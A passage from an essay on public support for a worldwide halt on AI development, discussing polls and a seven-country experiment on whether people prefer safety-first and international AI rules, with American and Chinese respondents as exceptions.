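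These polls measure whether people would accept falling behind China, or whether they want a pause at all. They do not compare support for the same halt with and without Chinese participation, the comparison that matters most for the scope of a rule. The climate experiments suggest that support would rise if more countries took part, but nobody can estimate the size of that effect from a poll about AI regulation in general.

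The closest evidence comes from an experiment in seven countries in December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of imaginary rules on AI at work, in policing and in war. The rules varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, were run by governments or companies, and were national or international. People chose rules that favoured safety about 12 percentage points more often than rules that favoured innovation. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, and was strongest for AI in war.

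In Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa, people preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg link these exceptions to the two countries' position as the leading AI powers. An international rule in their experiment did not necessarily bind a rival, so an American with no preference for international rules might still insist that China stop too. But the result is a problem for a worldwide halt, because it would most need the consent of the United States and China, where public support for international rules was weakest.
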